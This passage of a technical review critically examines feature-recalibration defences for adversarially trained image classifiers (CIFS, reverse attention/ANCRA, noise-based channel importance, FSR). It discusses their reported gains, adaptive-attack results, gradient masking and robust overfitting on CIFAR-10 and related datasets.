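| Top one | 87.63% | 47.24% | 47.24% | 47.24% |
| Top two | 83.86% | 48.72% | 54.96% | 51.23% |
| Top three | 83.49% | 47.59% | 55.39% | 49.91% |

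The network is barely more robust with a top-one module than with none, though the top-one module gives the highest clean accuracy. Going from one class to two raises robustness by 4.0 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.8. With three classes, the mask includes more irrelevant channels and robustness under the joint attack falls.

With the top two classes, the final output was correct for about 6% more images than the attacked probe. Yan and colleagues took this as evidence that the module cleans up features even after an attack has fooled the probe. But the figure of 54.96% matches their result for an attack on the earlier module alone. When they attacked both modules together, final accuracy was 51.45%, so much of the apparent correction may have come from the second module, which the attack on the earlier module did not target.

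### The adaptive attack

Yan and colleagues attacked CIFS with the same range of loss weights and targets as in their re-test of CAS. Accuracy under PGD-100 ranged from 48.70% to 52.82%, a spread of 4 points compared with 45 for CAS. Attacking only the final output gave 49.94%, so the gradient there was still useful to the attacker. In every setting, accuracy also fell from FGSM to PGD-20 to PGD-100, as expected from progressively stronger attacks. These results suggest that CIFS doesn't mask gradients as CAS does.

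These results don't rule out a better attack. As with CAS, the reported score is the lowest for any single attack setting, and using the most damaging setting for each image could lower it. None of the attacks specifically tried to push the true class out of the probe's top two. Raising two wrong classes above the true one is harder than raising one, but an attack that did so would remove the true class from the mask.

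### Robustness or less overfitting?

The main results compare networks at the end of training, when robust overfitting has already lowered the plain network's accuracy. The plain ResNet-18 peaked at 50.64% under PGD-20 around epoch 75 and ended at 46.62%. With CIFS, accuracy peaked around epoch 90 and stayed close to that level. The appendix also gives results at the best checkpoints. These are the PGD-100 figures, with the last-checkpoint result for the larger network taken from the conference slides by Yan and colleagues:

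| Network and dataset | Plain, last | CIFS, last | Plain, best | CIFS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.72% | 48.70% | 49.47% | 49.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 47.08% | 51.51% | 54.17% | 52.03% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.81% | 47.49% | 47.59% | 48.36% |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gain shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.3. On the larger network, a gain of 4.4 points becomes a loss of 2.1. A sizeable part of the gain remains only on SVHN, at 0.8 of 1.7 points. In all three rows, the plain network at its best checkpoint also beats the CIFS network at its last, though by just 0.1 points on SVHN, so stopping the plain network's training at the right time would have worked at least as well as training with CIFS to the end.

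Yan and colleagues thought it reasonable to compare networks at the end of training because adversarial training tends to overfit. Rice and colleagues found it easy to stop at the right time, which weakens that argument. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18. The checkpoint they chose this way reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

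In their tests, other remedies for overfitting followed much the same pattern as CIFS. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, peaked at 53.3% and ended at 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, peaked at 53.7% and ended at 50.9%. Neither raised the peak by much or ended above the early-stopped network. Only training on 500,000 additional images and choosing a good checkpoint clearly beat early stopping, reaching 59.8%.

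#### Why CIFS might slow overfitting

Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS reduces overfitting by switching off redundant channels, and that the lost capacity may explain the lower peak on the WideResNet. Rice and colleagues' experiments with networks of different widths support only the second suggestion. Wider networks reached higher peaks, so a loss of capacity could lower the peak. But narrower networks still overfitted, so reducing capacity wouldn't necessarily prevent the later decline. However, CIFS suppresses channels separately for each image, which may work differently from using a narrower network.

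*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) offers another possible explanation. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks using six methods and found 5,217 training images that every network misclassified even at its most robust checkpoint. They argue, and prove for a simplified two-layer network, that a network forced to fit such images confidently memorises noise, which eventually overwhelms the useful features it has learned. Perhaps a network that relies on a few channels per class has less capacity to memorise individual images. Comparing how CIFS and plain networks fit those difficult images late in training would test this directly.

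The evidence suggests that CIFS helps on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing overfitting. It may also make the ResNet-18 slightly more robust. At the best checkpoint, CIFS was ahead by 1.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 under C&W, but those attacks were weaker than PGD-100. CIFS lengthens a training epoch slightly, from 166 to 172 seconds, while early stopping shortens training.

### Other training methods and settings

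If CIFS improved features in general, it should also help other forms of adversarial training. Yan and colleagues tried it with TRADES and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which gradually strengthens the attack as training proceeds. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-100:

| Training | Without CIFS | With CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.56 / 44.72 | 83.86 / 48.74 |
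| FAT | 87.16 / 45.35 | 86.35 / 49.52 |
| TRADES | 83.96 / 48.83 | 85.20 / 43.65 |

CIFS helped FAT about as much as it helped standard training, but it lowered the robustness of TRADES by 5.2 points. Reduced overfitting could explain why CIFS didn't help TRADES, which had less to gain, but not why it lowered robustness so much. Yan and colleagues offer no explanation.

The mask used in training may be responsible. It always takes the true class into account, so it can hide some of an attack's effect on the final output. TRADES learns from attacked images only through the difference between the clean and attacked outputs, so a mask that makes those outputs more alike would weaken this training signal. The network would then be less prepared for test time, when the probe can leave out the true class. The harm may also be specific to the original training set-up, since Gonçalves and colleagues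 later found almost no change under PGD-100 when they combined CIFS with TRADES.

With standard training, one module after the last block raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 1.2 points and one after the second-last block raised it by 0.1, but using both raised it by 4.0. Yan and colleagues attribute the larger gain from using both to gradual refinement of the features. Setting the weight of the probes' losses too low or too high reduced accuracy. At 0.1, the probes were unreliable and clean accuracy fell to 75.2%. At 100, training put too little emphasis on the final output, clean accuracy fell to 75.4%, and accuracy under PGD-100 fell below that of the plain network.

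### AutoAttack and an independent re-test

Yan and colleagues tested CIFS with the same partial version of AutoAttack as CAS, using two of its four attacks on 2,000 images. At the last checkpoint, CIFS raised accuracy from 44.00% to 46.20% on the ResNet-18, a gain of 44 images, and from 47.20% to 49.75% on the WideResNet. These tests also came after overfitting had set in, and the appendix has no AutoAttack results for the best checkpoints.

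Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, retrained CIFS on a ResNet-18 and used all four attacks:

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W | Worst of four gradient attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.02% | 46.37% | 47.38% | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| With CIFS | 79.87% | 48.17% | 49.89% | 47.26% | 43.94% |

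The gradient attacks in the fourth column are FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W. CIFS was 1.8 points ahead of plain adversarial training when the network had to classify an image correctly under all four, but 0.2 points behind under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 5.2 points lower. Kim and colleagues, who were testing a rival module, used stronger weight decay for this network than Yan and colleagues had, which may have contributed to the lower clean accuracy. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues also found CIFS slightly behind plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

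## Reverse attention: weighting features by class importance before aligning them

CAS and CIFS both attach an extra classifier to measure how much each channel matters. In *Robust Representation Learning via Asymmetric Negative Contrast and Reverse Attention*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead used the weights of the network's existing final linear layer. They multiply an image's features by that layer's weights for its class, which they call reverse attention and present as a way to align clean and attacked features. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were 83% to 89% accurate under PGD, higher than their accuracy without an attack. When the attack also targeted the step that chooses the weights, most of the gain disappeared.

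### How the weighting works

Zhou and colleagues started from two shortcomings of adversarially trained networks. The features of clean and attacked versions of an image didn't match closely enough, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.9 and 0.99, and the features of images from different classes were too alike, with similarities of 0.4 to 0.8. Their two criteria for robust features are therefore alignment, which means that an image's clean and attacked features are close together, and exclusion, which means that both are far from the features of other classes.

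Reverse attention is meant to provide the alignment. If ω with subscripts k and c is the final layer's weight from channel k to class c, the weighted feature is

$$z'_k=\omega_{k,c}\,z_k,\qquad c=\begin{cases} y & \text{in training}\\ h(x) & \text{at test time}\end{cases}$$

where y is the true label and h(x) is the class that the network predicts. The final layer then processes the weighted features to give the logit for each class j:

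$$s_j=\sum_k \omega_{k,j}\,\omega_{k,c}\,z_k$$

This is the CAS formula with the final layer's own weights in place of the auxiliary classifier's. The loss has no separate alignment term. In training, all images with the same label get the same multipliers, including a clean image and its attacked version. The multipliers shrink channels with weights near zero, so differences in those channels matter less.

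The four-channel example shows both the benefit and the risk. The true class again has weights (1, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the rival has (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

| Weights applied | Squared distance, clean to attacked | Cosine similarity | Attacked image's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 0.79 | −0.5 |
| True class's, on both images | 1.81 | 0.91 | 3.75 |
| True class's on the clean image, rival's on the attacked one | 10.81 | −0.06 | −1.5 |

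Training always produces the case in the second row. At test time, an attack that changes the predicted class produces the case in the third row, where the weighting moves the two images' features further apart.

The weighting is also unlikely to correct a wrong prediction. With c as the chosen class, its own logit is a sum of squared weights times activations, which can't be negative after a ReLU. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ignoring constant offsets, another class j can overtake it only if

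$$\sum_k \omega_{k,j}^2\,z_k>\sum_k \omega_{k,c}^2\,z_k$$

so class j must have larger weights, positive or negative, on the active channels. If the classes have weights of similar size, the second pass mostly confirms the first. Zhou and colleagues' measurements fit this. In one network, the final output and two auxiliary outputs all had 81.81% clean accuracy, and under an adaptive attack they were within 0.02 points of each other.

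### The exclusion term and the full objective

The exclusion term compares each clean image x with an image x° from another class. It applies only when the network predicts the same class, h, for both:

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i)=h(x_i^{\circ})\big]\sqrt{\mathrm{sg}\big(p_h(x_i)\big)\;p_h(x_i^{\circ})}$$

Minimising E lowers the probability of the shared class only for x°, because the stop-gradient prevents E from moving the clean image. Zhou and colleagues used it to avoid what they call class confusion. If alignment pulls a clean image towards an attacked version that has crossed into the wrong class, and exclusion pushes the clean image out of its current class, both can move it over the boundary. They tried dividing the push between the two images, but moving only x° worked best. AR-AT later used a stop-gradient for a similar reason.

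To make x° a hard case, they attack it so that the network tends to mistake it for the clean image's class. This raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.4 points over choosing x° at random, and lengthened training from 6.9 to 9.3 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for plain TRADES.

The full method, ANCRA, adds the exclusion term to an existing adversarial training loss:

$$L_{\text{ANCRA}}=L_{\text{AT}}(x,x',y)+\zeta\,E$$

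The first term can be the loss of standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART, and ζ is 3 for the ResNet-18. Zhou and colleagues sum the losses on three outputs, one from the weighted features and two auxiliary ones from unweighted features in the last group of layers. The auxiliary losses are probably essential because, as in CAS, the choice of weights reveals the label during training.

### Ordinary and adaptive attacks

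Zhou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These are their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 under attacks that ignore the auxiliary outputs:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 80.90% | 58.41% | 44.35% | 42.14% |
| With ANCRA | 85.10% | 87.00% | 89.03% | 59.15% |
| TRADES | 78.92% | 59.60% | 48.40% | 45.44% |
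| With ANCRA | 81.70% | 82.74% | 82.96% | 59.70% |
| MART | 79.03% | 60.86% | 48.90% | 43.88% |
| With ANCRA | 84.88% | 87.95% | 88.56% | 59.62% |

All three ANCRA networks were more accurate under PGD than on clean images, and 40 steps of PGD did less damage than a single step of FGSM. CAS showed the same warning signs. The comparison with other defences also has problems. Zhou and colleagues list S2O, a rival method, at 40.09% clean accuracy and 44.00% under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a single network because AutoAttack can't make a network more accurate.

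As in CAS, a gradient attack on the final output can't see how to switch the weights. Reverse attention can also turn the attack in the wrong direction. For each channel, the gradient of the final margin is the gradient of the unweighted margin multiplied by the chosen class's weight, so a negative weight reverses its sign. In the four-channel example, with the true class's weights in place, the final margin is

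$$a_1+0.25\,a_2+0.5\,a_3+0.5\,a_4$$

An attacker following this gradient lowers channels 3 and 4, but lowering them strengthens the prediction that selects the weights. If the network initially misclassifies an image, the same reversal could push the prediction towards the correct class, which would explain why accuracy rose under attack.

Zhou and colleagues recognised that the auxiliary outputs matter at test time and ran adaptive attacks that include them:

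| Network and training | Attack | Without ANCRA | ANCRA, ordinary attack | ANCRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard | PGD-40 | 44.35% | 89.03% | 54.43% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | PGD-40 | 48.40% | 82.96% | 61.68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, MART | PGD-40 | 48.90% | 88.56% | 56.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, TRADES | AutoAttack | 51.11% | 65.87% | 51.85% |
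| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10, TRADES | AutoAttack | 50.79% | 66.28% | 51.99% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | PGD-40 | 16.30% | 31.24% | 17.87% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, MART | PGD-40 | 14.78% | 31.44% | 13.84% |

Under an adaptive version of AutoAttack, the gain on the two WideResNets shrinks from about 15 points to 0.7 and 1.2, a margin Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is not significant. They nevertheless used the ordinary AutoAttack scores to rank their ResNet-18 networks above entries on RobustBench, including one trained with synthetic images that had scored 58.50%. The adaptive version lowered the WideResNets' accuracy by 14 points. A similar drop would leave the TRADES-ANCRA ResNet-18 at about 45.5%, the same as plain TRADES.

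The adaptive PGD attack was probably too weak as well. Zhou and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, crafting images on an ordinary TRADES network with PGD-100 and showing them to the ANCRA version. Accuracy was 60.43%, lower than the 61.68% under adaptive PGD. The adaptive attacker had full access to the network, so its attack should have lowered accuracy much more than the black-box one. Plain TRADES, for example, scored 48.53% when attacked directly and about 59% to 60% on images crafted on other networks. On those transferred images, ANCRA was 2 to 3 points better than TRADES, about the same as its advantage on clean images.

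Varying the attack's weight on each output, as Yan and colleagues did for CAS, would be a stronger test. Gonçalves and colleagues didn't include reverse attention in their 2026 comparison of modules.

### What the ablation can separate

Zhou and colleagues added the two parts of ANCRA to TRADES separately. The figures for networks with reverse attention come from the adaptive attacks.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-40 | C&W |
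|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 78.92% | 59.60% | 48.40% | 47.59% |
| With exclusion | 80.77% | 63.44% | 54.18% | 49.84% |
| With reverse attention | 80.46% | 61.48% | 61.59% | 72.15% |
| With both | 81.70% | 61.56% | 61.68% | 72.36% |

Exclusion alone gives the more believable improvement. It changes only the training loss, so ordinary attacks work on the network as usual, and the results are in the expected order. Reverse attention gives a larger gain under PGD, but C&W becomes much weaker, as it did with CAS. Adding exclusion to reverse attention gains only another 0.1 points under PGD.

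This experiment can't separate the effect of weighting from the effect of alignment, because only the weighting is supposed to align the features. Removing the weighting from a trained network lowered its clean accuracy from 81.81% to 59.77%, but this shows only that the network had come to depend on it. Zhou and colleagues also measured the features directly and found that those of clean and attacked images were closer together than in other networks. However, they used PGD-10 as the attack, and ordinary PGD barely works on their network, so the features may be close only because the attack failed.

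Their evidence for exclusion has a related problem. Images of different classes had cosine similarities between −0.05 and 0.1. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so the cosine similarity between two lists of them can't be either. The measurements therefore probably used the weighted features. Multiplying the features of two classes by different weights separates the classes even if the underlying features still overlap.

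Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, pursued the same two aims with an explicit loss on unweighted features. For each image i, clean or attacked, their method (ATFS) adds

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\left(\eta_1\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_i'}}{S_i}+\eta_2\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_j}}{S_i}\right)$$

Here h is the feature vector scaled to length 1, and h′ is the same for the other version of the image. The sum over j covers the remaining images of the same class, P is the set of all these partners, and the weights η control how strongly the loss pulls each kind of pair together. S adds up the same exponentials over every pair that includes image i, whatever the other image's class. The loss therefore falls when features of the same class move closer together or features of different classes move apart.

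ATFS leaves the network unchanged at test time, so AutoAttack can be used without adaptation. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ATFS raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.7 points over standard adversarial training and 0.7 over TRADES, using checkpoints chosen on separate validation images. ANCRA kept gains of about this size under adaptive AutoAttack.

### Importance as tolerance to noise

A large weight shows that a channel affects a class's score, but not whether the prediction would survive a disturbance to that channel. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to measure this with noise. An information bottleneck limits how much information about the input can pass through a layer. They took adversarially trained networks with fixed weights and added random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer.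 For each image, they adjusted the noise level σ of every channel to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(z+\sigma\varepsilon),y\big)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}+\log\frac{\sigma_k^2}{v_k^2}-1\right)$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and v is the channel's natural variation. The first term penalises noise that makes the true label less likely, and the second keeps each noise level near the channel's natural variation. A channel counts as robust if its final noise variance exceeds the largest natural variance of any channel, and as non-robust otherwise.

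They then kept only one group of channels at a time. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, they found the groups from the clean images and applied them to attacked ones:

| Images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| C&W | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

Finding the groups requires the true label, so the middle column doesn't measure the accuracy of a usable defence. This is how a network with 79.73% clean accuracy can seem to reach 99.87%. The threshold makes the problem worse because the second term in the objective rises once a channel's noise exceeds its natural variation. A channel can then settle above the threshold only if extra noise makes the true label more likely. The "robust" group therefore includes channels where noise happened to help, as well as any that only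 tolerate it.

The non-robust channels are more informative about attacks. When Kim, Lee and Ro recomputed the groups on images that PGD had successfully attacked, the non-robust channels alone produced the same wrong class as the attack 93.43% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 65.84% on Tiny ImageNet.

They also built an attack that amplifies the gradients of these channels. It lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 to 17.1%, compared with 49.8% under AutoAttack, but the two figures may not be comparable because the new attack's objective penalises large changes instead of capping them. For one MART network, they also report 45.1% accuracy under FAB and 50.6% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so these attacks may not have used the same limits either.

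The channels that reverse attention weights most heavily can be the ones that tolerate the least noise. When a channel feeds straight into a linear layer, its noise changes the margin between two classes in proportion to the difference between their weights for that channel. In the four-channel example, channel 1 has twice the influence of channel 2, so reverse attention gives it twice the weight, but it tolerates only half as much noise.

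Final-layer weights require no extra computation and show whether a channel counts for or against a class, but they are the same for every image. Noise tolerance is specific to each image and accounts for any later layers, but it requires the label and a separate optimisation, and random noise is much milder than an attack. Neither method measures how far an attacker can move a channel. In the example, channels 2 and 4 have weights of equal size for the true class, but the attack leaves channel 2 unchanged and raises channel 4 by 1.5.

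## Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR): repairing harmful activations instead of discarding them

In 2023 Kim and colleagues argued that suppressing channels, as CAS and CIFS do, discards information, because an activation that misleads the network under attack may still contain clues to the true class. Their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), splits the activations into a helpful and a harmful part, corrects the harmful part and adds the two back together. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 to 2.3 points, but the correction seems to account for only part of this gain.

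### The case against suppression

The argument builds on a 2019 finding by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that networks can learn to classify images from patterns that attackers can easily change. These patterns carry real information about the class in clean images, so a defence that discards the activations they produce may lose something useful. In an attacked image, however, the attacker may have altered the patterns to indicate a different class. Kim and colleagues hypothesised that some evidence of the true class survives the attack.

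In the four-channel example, setting channels 3 and 4 to zero raised the attacked image's margin from −0.5 to 2.5. Zero is the best non-negative value for both channels, because any activation in them lowers the margin. But suppression can't restore the activation that channel 1 lost. A module that also raised channel 1 from 2 to its clean value of 3 would increase the margin to 3.5.

### Separation and recalibration

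FSR's separation network consists of three small convolutional layers. It gives a score r to every activation in the feature map f, not only to whole channels. A ResNet-18's last block produces 512 channels of 4 × 4 positions on CIFAR-10, so FSR assigns 8,192 scores per image. The module converts each score into a mask value m between 0 and 1, which divides the feature map in two:

$$f^+ = m\otimes f,\qquad f^-=(1-m)\otimes f$$

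The symbol ⊗ means multiplication activation by activation. During training, a small auxiliary classifier predicts the image's class from each part separately. If p⁺ and p⁻ are its class probabilities, the separation loss is

$$L_{\text{sep}}=-\log p^+_{y}-\log p^-_{y'}$$

where y is the true class and y′ is the wrong class that the full network rates highest. The loss is low when f⁺ contains the activations that support the true class and f⁻ contains those that support the most likely mistake.

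A recalibration network R, also with three convolutional layers, then computes a correction for the harmful part:

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\otimes R(f^-),\qquad L_{\text{rec}}=-\log \tilde p^-_{y}$$

The recalibration loss trains the same auxiliary classifier to predict the true class from the corrected part. The module passes on the sum of f⁺ and the corrected part, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_{\text{sep}}L_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}L_{\text{rec}}$$

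The first term is the loss of standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART, and both weights are 1.

Substituting the definitions gives a simpler expression for the module's output:

$$\tilde f = f^+ + \tilde f^- = f+(1-m)\otimes R(f^-)$$

FSR keeps the original feature map and adds a correction wherever the scores are low. As Kim and colleagues describe it, R ends with a ReLU, so the correction can't be negative and the module can't lower any activation. In the four-channel example, channels 3 and 4 would stay at 1.5 or higher, and the prediction would become correct only if the correction added more than 0.5 to channel 1. Only pooling and a linear layer follow the last block, so FSR would work there by outweighing the harmful activations.

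The module uses the labels y and y′ only during training. At test time it doesn't predict a class, so it avoids the weakness that made CAS and reverse attention easy to attack.

### The Gumbel-softmax mask

A mask of zeros and ones would split the feature map cleanly but, like the choice of mask in CAS, would give neither training nor an attacker a useful gradient. FSR instead uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of a random yes-or-no choice:

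$$m=\frac{e^{(\log\sigma(r)+g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log\sigma(r)+g_1)/\tau}+e^{(\log(1-\sigma(r))+g_2)/\tau}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r+g_1-g_2}{\tau}\right)$$

σ is the sigmoid function, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how close the mask values are to 0 or 1. The noise terms g₁ and g₂ each have the form −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, each activation goes mostly to the helpful part with probability σ(r) during training.

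Random noise at test time would make gradients vary between passes, the same problem that had complicated attacks on stochastic activation pruning. Kim and colleagues therefore fix u at its average of 0.5. The two noise terms are then equal and cancel, leaving a mask of σ(10r), the same function that CIFS uses in its sigmoid version.

| Score r | Chance of going mostly to the helpful part in training | Mask value at test time |
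|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.007 |

An attacker can follow the gradient through this mask, but the mask is nearly binary for scores far from zero, so the gradient there is small. The slope is 2.5 at a score of zero but only about 0.0005 at a score of 1. An adaptive attack could use a larger τ when computing gradients, or try to raise the scores of harmful activations directly. Kim and colleagues don't report testing either approach.

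The paper compares the soft mask with a hard one. With standard adversarial training, the hard mask improved accuracy by 1.4 points over no module when images had to withstand all of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W, but by only 0.15 points under AutoAttack. The soft mask's gains were 2.8 and 2.3 points. So the hard mask seems to weaken ordinary gradient attacks more than it improves robustness, and the soft mask has much less of this problem.

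### Typical gains and the 8.57-point headline

These are the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. "Worst of four" again refers to the four attacks just listed.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.02% | 48.22% | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| With FSR | 81.46% | 52.47% | 48.34% | 46.41% |
| TRADES | 86.31% | 50.74% | 47.89% | 46.81% |
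| With FSR | 84.49% | 52.27% | 49.28% | 48.45% |
| MART | 82.73% | 50.88% | 45.98% | 44.27% |
| With FSR | 83.28% | 54.80% | 48.36% | 46.55% |

FSR improves every robust accuracy in the table. It does better under AutoAttack than the versions of CAS and CIFS that Kim and colleagues trained. For standard adversarial training and MART, the gain from FSR under AutoAttack is a little over half the gain under PGD-20.

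The improvement of "up to 8.57%" in the paper's abstract comes from a VGG16 network trained on SVHN with TRADES, whose accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 45.99% to 54.56%. The same network gained 4.8 points on the worst of four attacks. With standard adversarial training on the same dataset and architecture, the gain fell from 10.1 points under FGSM to 5.7 under PGD-20 and 2.2 under PGD-100. Kim and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for SVHN.

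The gains on the worst of four attacks, in percentage points, show what is more typical:

| Network and dataset | Standard | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 1.39 | 2.38 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 1.40 | 3.18 | 2.33 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.68 | 2.02 | 2.53 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 1.53 | 4.83 | 3.09 |
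| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.84 | 2.07 | 1.29 |

The average is 2.0 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the small gains on CIFAR-100 to its low-resolution images, which they think have too little detail to separate similar classes such as boys and men. But CIFAR-10 images have the same resolution, so the number of similar classes probably matters too.

Part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting, as with CIFS. Kim and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and don't say whether they tested the best or the last checkpoint. Bai and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 scored 46.58% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, slightly above the 46.41% with FSR. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison is only a reason for doubt.

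#### Clean accuracy

FSR lowered clean accuracy in 11 of the 21 settings, by as much as 4.6 points for TRADES on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues explain that clean images contain no deliberately harmful activations, so a module that looks for them can damage useful ones.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the separation target. Training the harmful part to predict all classes equally, instead of the most likely wrong class, gave a clean accuracy of 85.16% on CIFAR-10, 3.7 points higher than with the standard design. Accuracy on the worst of four attacks was only 0.4 points lower, at 47.90%, so this target would be the better choice for many uses.

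#### Black-box attacks

Under NAttack, with up to 40,000 queries per image, FSR raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training from 39.55% to 52.65%. This 13-point gain is far larger than the 2.3-point gain under AutoAttack, and CAS showed a similar gap. Against attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50, FSR raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 points.

Kim and colleagues tested for gradient masking by checking that white-box attacks harmed their networks more than black-box attacks did. FSR passes this check, but the plain adversarially trained network fails it, even though nobody suspects that network of masking. Its accuracy is 39.55% under NAttack, a black-box attack, and 47.38% under C&W, a white-box attack. The two attacks may have used different perturbation budgets, and NAttack covered only 1,000 images. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that FSR does not mask gradients.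 AutoAttack gives better evidence, because the FSR module is deterministic and includes no hard choice of class.

### What recalibration contributes

Kim and colleagues removed each stage of the module and retrained the network. They also replaced the separation network with simpler rules for choosing which activations to recalibrate. All versions used a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

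| Version | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| Harmful part discarded | 47.32% | 44.96% |
| All activations recalibrated | 47.60% | 45.47% |
| Random activations recalibrated | 46.77% | not reported |
| Smallest activations recalibrated | 46.42% | not reported |
| Full FSR | 48.34% | 46.41% |

The most direct test of recalibration against suppression compares the full module with the version that discards the harmful activations. The full module scores 1.0 points higher on the worst of four attacks and 1.5 points higher under AutoAttack.

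In a second experiment, they kept the trained FSR network but passed on only some of its features. The harmful features alone gave 28.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, and recalibrating them raised it to 44.52%. The recalibration network receives only the harmful features, so this gain suggests that they still contain information about the true class. Some of that information could also come through the mask, because the separation network computes its scores from the whole feature map.

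Most of that information duplicates what the helpful part already contains. The helpful part alone gave 45.82%, so adding the corrected features at test time contributed just 0.6 points, a quarter of FSR's total gain. Discarding the harmful part from the start gave only 44.96%, so recalibration probably helps more by changing what the network learns during training than by recovering evidence from an attacked image.

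Kim and colleagues also measured how close the features of attacked images lay to those of clean images of the same class, by classifying each attacked image by a vote among its five nearest clean neighbours. Accuracy was 66.21% with the helpful part alone and 70.91% with the full output. With 20 neighbours, the figures were 61.58% and 65.88%. The corrected features therefore made a larger difference by this measure than under AutoAttack.

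### Added capacity as an explanation

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that recalibration blocks mainly add learnable parameters and that their layers differ little from those in the rest of the network. FSR increases a ResNet-18's parameters from 11.17 to 12.43 million (11%) and its computation by 3.6%. A training epoch takes 120 seconds instead of 114.

Some of the ablation results support this objection. Recalibrating every activation, without identifying which ones are harmful, amounts to adding a few convolutional layers with their own classification loss. Yet it achieves about three-quarters of FSR's gain on the worst of four attacks and 59% of its gain under AutoAttack. Recalibrating randomly chosen activations gains 1.3 points, compared with FSR's 2.8.

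However, the number of parameters alone is a poor explanation for FSR's gain in robustness. A plain WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-18 but reached 48.52% accuracy on the worst of four attacks, almost the same as the ResNet-18 with FSR. Placing modules after both of the last two blocks gave 46.91%, worse than a single module after the last block despite the extra layers. A module after the first or second block gave no gain. Accuracy under attack also generally fell as Kim and colleagues reduced the weight of either the separation or the recalibration loss below 1, which leaves the layers unchanged.

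The extra losses therefore matter as well as the extra layers. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether dividing activations into helpful and harmful ones is necessary to benefit from them, which would mean replacing the module with ordinary layers of the same size and an equally strong auxiliary loss. The closest comparison is the version that recalibrates everything, but it has fewer added parameters because it lacks the separation network. It scores 0.9 points lower under AutoAttack. That difference is the best available estimate of what the learned split contributes, though it could include a small effect of capacity.

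### Later recalibration methods and FTA2C

Other methods also correct fragile features and add them back, but they split the features differently. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) separates them by frequency. Attacks mainly disturb high-frequency features, which correspond to fine detail, and some earlier defences filtered these out. This method instead passes the high-frequency features through a three-layer convolutional network and adds the result to the low-frequency features. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies recalibration to models that combine several views of the same object. For each view, a small network trained with a classification loss much like FSR's corrects the features identified as adversarial, and the model adds them to the clean ones.

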